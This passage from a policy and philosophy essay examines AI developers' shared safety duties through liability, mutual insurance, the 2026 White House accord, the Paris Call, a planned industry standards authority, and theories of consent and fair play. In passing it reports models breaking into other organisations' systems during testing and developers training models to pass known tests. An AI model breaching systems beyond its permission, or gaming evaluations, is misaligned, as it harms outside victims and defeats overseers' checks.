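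The aim is to give each firm a reason to watch its rivals. Developers might agree on safety practices and outside audits, or share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour in models. Friedman suggests an explicit exemption from competition law for such agreements. Firms might take more risks if they expected their rivals to pay, so in the simplest version rivals would pay only after the firm at fault had run out of money. Friedman worries that this could destroy a firm close to an important safety discovery, and considers other triggers for their payments, such as a fixed sum.

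Friedman would share liability much more widely than Tsalidis (2026), *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill from the Future of Life Institute. The bill would allow companies that help supply the same AI product to be held liable together for harm. Friedman would also charge firms that had nothing to do with the product. A careful developer could fairly object to paying for a rival's recklessness, especially if the rival had refused to let it see anything. This objection is weaker if the law also gives developers a way to inspect one another, as INPO does for nuclear operators.

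The history of Price-Anderson suggests that a charge firms pay only after a disaster may not be enough to make them police each other. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* therefore recommends that the law require developers to buy insurance against catastrophes in advance, ideally from a mutual like NEIL. The insurer would check their safety practices before covering them, and could pay for safety research that no single firm has enough reason to fund. As owners of the mutual, developers could vote for its board and so have some say over each other's conduct. Cristian Trout, who makes this proposal, works for a company that insures AI products, though it did not fund the research.

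Trout adds that even well-intentioned developers need to check one another. Suppose ten firms each consider releasing the same kind of dangerous model, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one releases it is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A firm that had to convince an insurer or its rivals first would be less likely to act on such a mistake.

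Insurers may not want this role. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that many seem ready to exclude AI from ordinary business policies because they can't price the risks. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion, while Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes filling some of the gap with catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest in normal years but lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

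Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, has a more basic objection to relying on liability. Society depends heavily on developers to discover the risks of their own models, and liability can have perverse effects on firms in that position. Ramakrishnan wants to empower government bodies or neutral experts to investigate models before they cause harm. INPO's record supports this, since its inspectors didn't have to wait for an accident or a lawsuit.

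### Where the comparison fails

INPO inspects a few well-understood reactor designs at fixed sites, and an engineer from one plant can usually recognise bad practice at another. Frontier models differ from one another and change within months, and researchers are still working out how to test them, so a grade of 1 would mean much less for a developer than for a power station.

INPO also has a regulator behind it. At Peach Bottom, the NRC could close the plant and keep it closed until the company changed. Developers in the United States don't need a licence like a nuclear plant's to build or run a model, so an AI industry body could criticise a reckless firm but would have no equivalent regulator to turn to. Mandatory insurance would help only if the government stopped uninsured firms from operating.

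American utilities mostly sold electricity in their own territories, where they had no competitors, so they lost little by showing their methods to one another. The Oil & Gas Journal observed, when the oil industry considered copying INPO, that regulated utilities also had less to fear from competition law than oil companies did. Competition has since made INPO's work harder. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an INPO executive said that new reactor companies want to protect their designs, and that INPO is negotiating confidentiality agreements with some of them just to be able to talk.

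Competition can also remove the joint interest. Customers of a utility with a failing reactor couldn't switch to the utility in the next state, but a business that loses faith in one AI model can switch to another the same day. If a developer loses 40 from the stricter rules that follow a rival's accident but gains 45 in new business, it comes out 5 ahead. Developers share an interest in avoiding a disaster that would turn the public against AI altogether, but they may not share one in preventing smaller failures.

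Foreign rivals are a further difficulty. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, nuclear operators from many countries formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which now has more than 120 members with over 430 reactors, according to INPO's *Our history*. They could cooperate across borders partly because they rarely competed for customers, whereas Chinese and American AI developers often do. An American law requiring insurance also might not reach a Chinese firm whose models anyone can download.

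In the ten-firm example, suppose three are foreign firms that refuse the safety measure. The other seven each pay 2 and save 3.5, so the measure is still worth adopting. But if the measure also slows their releases and each loses 2 in sales to the foreign firms, each ends up 0.5 worse off than if no firm had adopted it.

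## The White House accord, the Paris Call and the firms that did not sign

In the autumn of 2026, developers could sign two public documents on AI safety, one at the White House and one in Paris. Some signed both, some only one, and some seem to have signed neither. Signing is the most obvious way for a firm to take on a duty, whether or not it shares an interest with its rivals. It is less clear how much the signatures commit firms to, and whether a firm can agree to such a document without signing it.

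### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September President Trump held a lunch at the White House for leaders of large American technology companies, and six of the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain that "super intelligence" is just Trump's preferred name for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for SpaceXAI, still widely known as xAI. Greg Brockman signed as OpenAI's president, and Trump also signed.

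The text fits on one page. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of it, including the four things each company should have:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The controls should also stop models from hacking into systems "in unintended ways".
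2. An internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The wording about hacking reflects the testing breaches that several signers had disclosed since July. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that on the day of the lunch the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models broke into other organisations' systems. A board committee that hears directly from safety staff might have learned of those warnings.

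The document is also called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but most of it doesn't require joint action. Its opening statement makes every company responsible for "its own technology", and Google can appoint an auditor regardless of what Meta does. The six companies may still have a joint commitment, under Gilbert's account, to carry out their separate tasks. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which is the only task they have to do together.

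Zuckerberg was the accord's main author, according to reports summarised in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (Stan, 2026). The idea came from a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner a week earlier. Zuckerberg sent round a draft before the lunch, Huang helped gather support, and he and government officials helped shape the text. Earlier that month, Zuckerberg had reportedly advised Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

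The accord sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. A promise can be morally binding even if no court would enforce it, but a president can't make a promise binding by announcing that it is. The accord binds the six companies only if they meant to commit themselves by signing, which they could hardly deny after Trump published their signatures. Duball observes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that when Trump listed the agencies that could deal with bad actors, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that mislead consumers.

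### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no dates either. On 3 December the signers met Trump's AI task force and agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*. By the end of 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The last deadline is less firm, since the White House said only that each company "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the same date to review its compliance, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

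Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A firm could hire an auditor on 30 December, meet the hiring deadline, and still have no audit a year later.

None of the deadlines had passed when the White House announced them, so there was little compliance to measure. Anthropic and OpenAI had already let METR and other evaluators work inside their companies, which may partly meet the third commitment. But that commitment is about whether a company's controls work, which testing a model may not show. For example, an evaluator could establish that a model can break into a bank's systems without checking whether its developer would notice if it did.

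### The Paris Call

On 9 November the French presidency published a second document, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the signers included six countries, among them France and Canada, and ten companies. They promised outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts about serious incidents, and ways of shutting models down. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

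The Paris Call comes closer to the language of joint duty than anything in the White House accord. In the version the Dutch government published, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signers speak of "our collective responsibility to protect citizens, businesses and institutions" and say that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The promise about alerts also suits a joint duty, since an alert is useful only if somebody else receives it and responds.

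The promise about testing is weaker. Emmanuel Macron said participants in AI talks in Paris had backed independent public assessments of advanced models, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026). But a firm that signed the Call can still decide that outside testing is not appropriate for a particular model.

| Developer | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
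| OpenAI, Anthropic | Signed | Signed |
| Google, Meta | Signed | Did not sign |
| SpaceXAI, Nvidia | Signed | No signature known |
| Microsoft | Attended, did not sign | Signed |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Signed |
| Amazon | Attended, did not sign | No signature known |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot | Did not sign | No signature known |

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the White House lunch, but their companies stayed out of the accord. Neither company's reasons are known, though Microsoft signed the Paris Call and so doesn't object to safety pledges as such.

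### Express, tacit and hypothetical consent

Consent is express when someone gives it in words or by a recognised sign, such as a signature. It is tacit when someone gives it through conduct or silence, in conditions where these count as agreeing. Hypothetical consent is the agreement someone would have given if asked, usually on the assumption that they were rational and well informed.

The distinction between express and tacit consent is central to John Locke's *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). Locke argued that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody can come under another's political authority without consenting to it. Since few people have sworn allegiance to their government, he relied heavily on tacit consent. He thought anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or merely travels on its highways tacitly agrees to obey its laws while there.

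This makes it very hard to avoid consenting. David Hume replied in 1748 that, by the same reasoning, a man carried onto a ship while asleep consents to the captain's authority by staying aboard, although he can leave only by jumping into the sea.

Locke's argument would not help the signers of the accord in any case. His traveller uses a road that the government looks after. Microsoft, Google and Meta sell AI in the same market, but they don't own it, so they can't make acceptance of their accord a condition of entering it.

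The philosopher A. John Simmons worked out in the 1970s when silence does count as consent. In his example, the chairman of a company's board says that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and asks if anyone objects. Nobody speaks, and the members have thereby agreed to come on Tuesday. Simmons thinks that silence amounts to consent in such a case because five conditions hold:

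1. It is clear that the situation calls for consent, and the person knows this.
2. There is a reasonable period for objecting, and the person knows how to object.
3. The person knows when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting would not have extremely harmful consequences for the person.

To show why the fourth condition matters, Simmons imagines a chairman who asks objectors to signal by cutting off an arm. Silence at that meeting would not show consent. He concludes that few citizens have tacitly consented to their governments, since hardly any government has ever asked them whether they consent.

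### The guest who does not sign

Suppose a chief executive goes to the White House lunch, reads the draft, raises no objection and leaves without signing. By Simmons's conditions, the company has not consented. The first condition fails because the accord had a place for signatures, so everyone at the table could see that signing was the way to agree. A guest who didn't sign had no reason to think that silence would also count as consent.

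The result could be different if the host of the lunch had announced that he would name every company present as a supporter unless its representative objected before coffee. A guest who understood this and kept quiet would have consented to being named, provided that objecting was safe. Fear of embarrassment in front of rivals would not invalidate that consent, but a realistic fear of losing billions of dollars in government contracts might. A guest who did consent would have agreed only to be called a supporter. The host would have to make a clearer announcement for silence to count as a promise to hire an auditor.

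The six signers also can't turn a rival's silence into consent by declaring that it counts. The chairman in Simmons's example could do something like this because the members had joined his board and accepted how it worked. The uncle and nephew in the English case *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862) had no such arrangement. The uncle wrote offering to buy a horse from his nephew, and added that he would consider it his if he heard nothing more. The nephew never replied, and the court held that there had been no sale.

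Microsoft and Amazon, however, both signed the voluntary commitments that President Biden's White House obtained in July 2023, which included testing by outsiders. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) records that the companies intended these to last until regulation covered much the same issues. Amazon therefore could not justify stopping all outside testing of powerful new models by pointing out that it did not sign the 2026 accord.

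A supporter of the accord might still argue that any reasonable developer would have agreed to it. In the ten-firm example, every firm was better off by 3 if all ten adopted the safety measure than if none did, so each had reason to accept a rule binding them all. John Rawls made hypothetical agreement famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it.

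Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Suppose that on Monday I would have sold you a painting for $100 because I didn't know its value, and on Tuesday I learn that it is a masterpiece. You can't demand it for $100 on Wednesday just because I would have agreed on Monday. Surgeons operate on unconscious patients who would have agreed, but only because they can't ask them. Microsoft can be asked, and it did not sign. If a firm would have agreed under ideal conditions, that may show that the terms are fair. The firm would then have a reason to follow them because they are fair, not because it would have agreed.

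### What the signers owe when the terms are vague

The accord calls for "robust" controls and an "independent" auditor without defining either word. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, criticises it for leaving companies free to define the scope of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). Even so, a signer would clearly break this vague promise by hiring no auditor or by appointing its own subsidiary. A two-week review by consultants who also sell the company other services is harder to judge.

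The eighteenth-century philosopher William Paley argued that a person who makes an ambiguous promise must keep it in the sense in which they believed the other party understood it at the time. His example is the conqueror Timur, who promised a garrison that he would shed no blood if it surrendered, and then buried the soldiers alive. Under Paley's rule, if Google knew that the government expected auditors to see internal records, it owes its auditor access to them. The rule doesn't settle matters on which nobody expected anything definite, such as how often audits should happen. The signers have some freedom there, but they also promised to meet about standards, and they should use those meetings to fill such gaps.

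### Signing under pressure

A company that signed might later say it had no real choice. The President was hosting, the industry had just admitted to a series of break-ins, and a company that refused might have worried about its government contracts. Locke held that promises extorted by unjust force do not bind, although Gilbert would say that even a forced joint commitment creates some kind of obligation.

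A government may properly pressure an industry to police itself by threatening legislation, because it has a right to legislate. But it would be wrong to threaten one company with the loss of a contract for unrelated work, and a promise made under that threat would be open to challenge. There are no reports of such a threat in September. The signers also had little reason to fear legislation, since Trump opposes new AI safety laws. Two of the largest companies at the lunch declined to sign, which suggests that refusing was possible, at least for a firm of their size. Anthropic was more exposed, since Trump's supporters had been attacking Amodei for wanting to slow AI development. Amodei signed and told reporters that the accord was only "a start", which sounds more like he was unhappy with its limits than reluctant to sign.

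If the White House had bullied a company into signing, this would mainly weaken the White House's own complaint when the company failed to comply. Customers who relied on the signature had no part in the bullying, so the company would at least owe them a warning that it did not intend to do what they expected, as it would on Scanlon's account of assurance.

### Signing in the expectation that others will comply

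Each company presumably signed because it expected the other five to comply. If Meta hires no auditor, Google might seem free to dismiss its own, since it no longer has the deal it thought it was making.

A reason for making a promise isn't automatically a condition of it. Someone who joins a choir because her friend is joining still owes her membership fee if the friend drops out, unless she made her friend's membership a condition. The accord has no known clause releasing a company when another defaults. An audit at Google is useful whatever happens at Meta, because it makes Google's models safer. The promise to meet about standards is different because Google can't hold a meeting alone. If the other companies stop coming, Google only has to remain willing to meet.

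A conditional promise would be hard to apply here anyway. The auditors report to each company's board, and no public body collects the results, so Google might never find out how thorough Meta's audit was.

### Whether a signature binds later management

Brockman or Pichai may have left their companies by the time an auditor finds a problem that is expensive to fix. Locke thought that a father's promises could not bind his children, and a new chief executive might claim the same exemption from a predecessor's promises. The comparison fails if the company itself made the promise, as Collins and Lawford-Smith think a company can. The company still exists after the executive who signed has left, and its new managers take on its promises along with its assets.

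This depends on whether the company itself decided to sign. The fourth commitment concerns the board, and a chief executive can't ordinarily create a board committee alone. If a company had not consulted its board before the lunch, its chief executive may have promised something only the board could deliver.

Simmons's conditions are useful here too. When the President publishes a company's signature, the directors know about it, have every opportunity to object, and can easily do so with a press release. Nobody set a date by which they had to object, so the third condition is not strictly met. But a board that stayed silent in September, and again when the White House announced deadlines in December, can't credibly disown the promise the following summer.

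Later management could still ask to be released from the promise. If the company made it only to the Trump administration, that administration or a later one could release it. But the signers also said they wanted to build trust with customers and the public, who have no way to release a company. The fairest course for a company that can no longer accept the terms is to withdraw openly and explain why, so that nobody keeps relying on audits that have stopped.

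### What the 2023 pledges achieved

The 2023 White House commitments are the best evidence of what companies do after such a signing. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* examined all 16 companies that signed them in three rounds between July 2023 and July 2024. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text, such as whether a company has its models tested by outsiders. They searched each company's publications up to the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if they found enough evidence that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise.

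The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple, which signed last, scored lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need in order to copy it. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

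A company with a low score may still have kept its promises. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company has good reason to keep quiet about how it guards its model weights. Some of the signers barely develop models and had few weights to protect. It is also unclear whether signing led to the high scores, because OpenAI might have tested its models just as much if it had never signed. The study measures what companies can show they have done, and the public could confirm only about half of what the average signer had promised.

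The wording made some of the promises easy to keep. In the first round, commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market, and in the second, only those more powerful than the company's own best model. A company could release a weaker model without outside testing and still comply.

The researchers recommend that future commitments be precise, fit the companies that make them, and let the public check the results. The 2026 accord is somewhat more precise than the 2023 commitments, because hiring an auditor by 31 December is easier to verify than "empowering" a safety team. It does little to fit its terms to each company, since Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, accepted the same terms as OpenAI. It also repeats the main fault of 2023 by not requiring signers to publish what their auditors find.

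### Critics and defenders of the accord

Zuckerberg defended the accord as a beginning that the whole industry could accept, and David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, which favours limited government, gave more qualified support in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), calling the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions unanswered. The defenders have a reasonable case. Trump opposed legislation and Congress was deadlocked, so the likely alternative in September was no federal commitment. The accord also put Google, Meta and Musk's company on record as accepting outside audits, and critics can now hold them to it.

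In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026), James Görgen objects that the accord has no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. The French group CeSIA similarly says that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power. The December deadlines only partly answer Görgen's objection. The task force can now ask whether a company has hired an auditor, but it has announced no consequence for a company that hasn't.

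Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center goes further, arguing in remarks quoted by Duball that only legal liability, regulation and a change in "the race dynamics" can reduce the risks. This seems too strong for every risk, since an outside auditor could well catch a badly configured test before a model gets onto the internet. But Pascal is right that the accord doesn't change the race. A signer that delays a model to fix what its auditor found may lose customers to Amazon or DeepSeek, neither of which promised to hire an auditor.

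## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI and the duty of fair play

A developer that hasn't joined a safety agreement can still benefit from its rivals' precautions. If six companies pay for audits and their models cause fewer accidents, a seventh can sell its own unaudited models to a less worried public. Under the principle of fair play, the seventh company may owe a share of the burden, even though it never agreed to the scheme. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up, is a good test of this principle.

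### From a July proposal to a planned authority

The plan grew out of *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay Demis Hassabis published on 14 July 2026, when he was still running Google DeepMind. He proposed an American standards body that the industry would mostly pay for and the federal government would oversee. The body would choose benchmarks, and a developer whose model scored above certain thresholds would count as a "Frontier Lab".

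At first, these developers would voluntarily hand over new models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model from any country would have to pass them before release in the United States. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Developers would help write the first tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass.

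Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the idea, as Fortune (2026) reported. Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred something stronger, a federal agency that could from its first day block a model's release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis hoped to have the body he proposed running before the end of the year. The White House was soon reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations.

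The government's part in the plan then stalled. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, and that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. Stan (2026) adds in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order had too little support within the administration. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three firms would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the authority by the end of the year or early in 2027. As far as is publicly known, it had not opened by early December.

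The authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, and set qualifications for auditors. It would also explain how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises. This could fill some gaps in the White House accord, such as what makes an auditor independent.

A US government office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already tests some models, and the planners disagree about whether the authority should run tests too. They have not settled who can join or set out how the authority would enforce its rules. They don't expect to cover Meta or most developers of open models at first, 李 reports, but could do so later if those developers' models became capable enough.

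### How American brokers came to need a membership

Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit, funded by its members' fees, that writes and enforces rules, licenses people who work in securities, and resolves disputes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it.

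In 1938 Congress allowed brokers who traded outside the stock exchanges to form associations that would police their members under the SEC's supervision. They founded the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) the following year. Membership was voluntary at first, but the law let members deny nonmembers the discounts they gave one another. A broker who stayed out had to pay the same prices as the public, which made some kinds of business hardly worth doing.

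Some brokers stayed out anyway, and from the 1960s the SEC regulated them directly, so two organisations were doing much the same job. Congress ended this in 1983 by requiring nearly all brokers who dealt with the public to join an association, which in practice meant the NASD. In 2007 the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA.

Hassabis's proposal would similarly move from voluntary testing to a legal requirement. Without the government, the planned authority could achieve no more than the brokers did in 1939. Its members might persuade insurers or large customers to avoid models it hadn't approved, but they couldn't make anyone join. If a developer that stays out has any duty to cooperate, that duty must be moral.

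### Zuckerberg's objection

Zuckerberg told NBC News in September, "I don't think that we need some kind of industrywide coordination" (quoted by Reuters in *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*, The Express Tribune, 2026). He said that each developer should take whatever time it needs when it finds a problem, and that there is "plenty of commercial incentive to get this right". He was answering calls for a collective slowdown, but his reasoning applies equally to common standards. He had already said on 15 September that competition and liability give each company enough reason to act on its own (*Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely*, CNA, 2026).

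*Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* (Kitson, 2026) quotes his explanation that people won't want to use agents that are "misaligned with them". This is a good argument about some failures. A company whose AI agent deletes customers' files will soon lose customers. But customers have much less reason to punish a developer for harm to other people. A criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital has no reason to stop using it, and Hugging Face was not a customer of OpenAI when OpenAI's models got into its systems. Liability might cover some of that harm, if the victims can find out who caused it and the developer can afford to pay.

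Zuckerberg's conduct was also less individualist than his remarks. A few days after Reuters reported the interview, he signed the accord he had drafted, which commits Meta to meet regularly with its rivals about standards.

### The complaints of smaller developers

Other critics object less to common rules than to the companies writing them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American firms of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails and says "the dispute is over who writes them", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He also told the Canadian Press that "a small group of companies in Silicon Valley" should not be in charge of safety, Winnipeg Free Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026) reports.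 Information Age's headline *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026) attributes a similar criticism of the large firms to Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive.

Gomez competes with these firms and would benefit from lighter rules, but developers had recently experienced being left out. In August the White House agreed with the leading companies on a voluntary procedure for reviewing models before release, and declined to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed it, and that it seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Such an exemption saves their developers some trouble, but some feared losing business because customers might prefer closed models that appeared to have the government's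 approval.

Some people in the industry worry that the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI will make it harder for new competitors to enter the market, especially developers of open models, who may have no part in writing the standards.

### Hart and Rawls on fair play

Hart stated the principle of fair play in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955). He wrote that when people restrict their liberty by following rules in a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited from theirs.

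Suppose the households in a town stop watering their lawns during a drought so that the reservoir will last until autumn. One household waters its lawn at night. The reservoir lasts anyway because everyone else has held back, but the neighbours can fairly complain. Although the household never promised them anything, it has a duty to them because it relied on their sacrifice and refused to make the same one.

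John Rawls gave the principle a more exact form in *Legal Obligation and the Duty of Fair Play* (1964). He considered a just scheme that benefits everyone in it, but only if nearly all of them cooperate. Cooperating requires some sacrifice from each person, and someone who doesn't cooperate can still benefit. Rawls held that a person who has accepted the benefits of such a scheme has a duty to do his part.

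So no developer yet owes the Standards Authority anything on grounds of fair play, because that duty depends on burdens others are actually bearing, and the authority's members have not borne any. By contrast, the duties to organise that Collins derives from what strangers could achieve together can exist before anyone has done anything. A developer that the authority doesn't admit or cover also can't be shirking its part, because it has not been given one. If the planners left Meta out of the first round, they can't accuse it of free-riding for being outside.

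The duty would also be owed to the members, since they made the sacrifice. They could therefore excuse a small developer from its share, but they could not waive any right the public has to pooled incident reports.

### Nozick's loudspeakers

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick attacked the principle of fair play with an example. The other 364 adults in your neighbourhood set up a public-address system and assign each person, including you, a day to play records, read out the news, or tell amusing stories over it. You have enjoyed the broadcasts and sometimes opened your window to hear them better. After 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thinks it is obvious that you don't have to give up your day.

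Nozick argues that people can't create a debt just by benefiting someone. If they could, a stranger could throw books into your house and then demand payment. By the same reasoning, three developers can't start an expensive safety programme and then demand payment from Mistral because the programme increased its sales.

A natural reply is that a day of your time may be worth more to you than a year of broadcasts. Nozick anticipated this and argued that the principle would be wrong even if you gained more than you gave up. You might enjoy the broadcasts more than a free day and still prefer to spend the day on something you would enjoy even more.

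### Accepting a benefit and merely receiving it

Simmons defends a narrower version of fair play in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). He points out that Rawls spoke of accepting benefits, while the listener in Nozick's story only receives them, so the story doesn't refute what Rawls said.

Simmons calls a benefit readily available if people have to do something to get it and can easily do without it. In one of his examples, some neighbours dig a well. Jones refuses to help, but once the well is finished he secretly takes water from it. He has made no agreement, and has even said he wants nothing to do with the project, but he owes his neighbours a share of the work because he took the water.

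Other benefits are open, meaning people receive them unless they go to great trouble to avoid them. Police patrols make a street safer for everyone who lives there, including those who voted against the patrols. Simmons thinks people can accept an open benefit too, but only if they take it willingly and knowingly. They have to understand that it comes from other people's cooperation and think it worth doing their share in return. He doubts that many citizens see government benefits this way, so he concludes that fair play gives few of them a duty to obey the law.

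This makes the duty depend heavily on what the recipient believes. Huang has said that the idea of AI destroying humanity "is not grounded on science". A developer that sincerely agreed would see no benefit in a scheme to prevent such a disaster, and so would owe nothing, even if the scheme had saved the company.

### Klosko's conditions for goods nobody can avoid

The political theorist George Klosko holds that people can owe a share of certain open benefits whether or not they have accepted them. In *The Principle of Fairness and Political Obligation* (1992), he sets three conditions:

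1. The benefit is worth what the recipient has to contribute.
2. The benefit is presumptive, meaning that we can assume anyone needs it for an acceptable life, whatever else they want.
3. The scheme shares its benefits and burdens fairly.

National defence is Klosko's main example of a presumptive benefit, and protection from epidemics is another. Nozick's broadcasts fail the second condition, as do most pleasant things that neighbours might do for one another, so on Klosko's version neighbours can't put you under an obligation by doing them.

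Simmons replied to an early statement of this argument in 1987, arguing that needing something doesn't turn a bystander into a participant. A person might need protection and still prefer to provide it for herself, or think her neighbours have chosen an extravagant way to provide it. And if the need is great enough to override her preferences, the need itself may create the duty, with fairness adding nothing.

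The drought example suggests that fairness does matter in addition to the risk of harm. Suppose the reservoir is the town's only source of drinking water. A household that waters its lawn is at fault partly because people could go thirsty, as Simmons would expect. But even if watering the lawn doesn't affect how long the water lasts, the household treats its neighbours unfairly by leaving all the restraint to them.

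### Test methods, public trust and accidents avoided

Suppose the authority opens and develops a reliable test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. A developer outside the authority that ignores the test owes nothing for it. But if the developer gets hold of the test, runs it and tells customers that its model passed, it is like Jones at the well. The members can fairly ask it to help pay for the next version, or at least to report any faults it finds. If the members instead publish the test for anyone to use, a developer that uses it takes advantage of nobody. Using one test also doesn't commit a developer to the authority's other rules, such as those on reporting incidents.

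A developer can't decline public trust in the same way. If the authority's work makes businesses less nervous about AI, some of them will buy from outsiders. On Simmons's account, an outsider accepts this benefit only if it knows where the extra trust comes from and thinks it worth the burden of contributing. Few firms would admit to that, although one that advertised its models as meeting the authority's standards would come close. Klosko's account doesn't support the members' claim either, because extra sales are not something that everyone needs. The authority might even reduce trust in outsiders, as the developers of open models feared in August. Fair play therefore doesn't bind a developer just because greater public trust in AI increases its sales.

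Fewer accidents are a more serious benefit. Everyone, including a developer's staff and owners, needs working hospitals, banks and power stations, and no company can operate without them. Protection from models that attack such systems seems as good a candidate for a presumptive benefit as protection from epidemics. Klosko wrote about people's duties to their political communities, so applying his conditions to companies is an extension, but the same reasoning applies.

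Whether the benefit is worth its cost depends on the developer. In the ten-firm example, when five firms adopt the safety measure, an outsider saves 2.5 a year without paying anything. If it joined them, it would pay 2 and save 3, leaving it 1 better off than without the scheme. Klosko's first condition therefore holds here, and the outsider can't object that its share costs too much.

A start-up that would lose only 20 from an accident, instead of 100, saves 0.1 from each adopter. If it joined the five, it would save 0.6 and pay 2, leaving it 1.4 worse off than with no scheme. Fair play doesn't require it to pay that much. It may still have a duty to make its model safe because the model could hurt people, but that duty doesn't depend on what it receives from its rivals.

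Where fair play binds an outsider, the members can ask it to bear a comparable burden, but they can't necessarily insist that it join. If Meta tested its models as thoroughly as the members tested theirs, and delayed releases when it found a problem, it would protect the members as much as they protected it. Zuckerberg's approach could therefore be fair on testing. It works less well for incident reports, because a firm that fixes its failures without reporting them learns from the members' reports, while the members learn nothing from its failures. To do its part, the firm would have to publish its reports or send them to the pool.

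### Rules that keep competitors out

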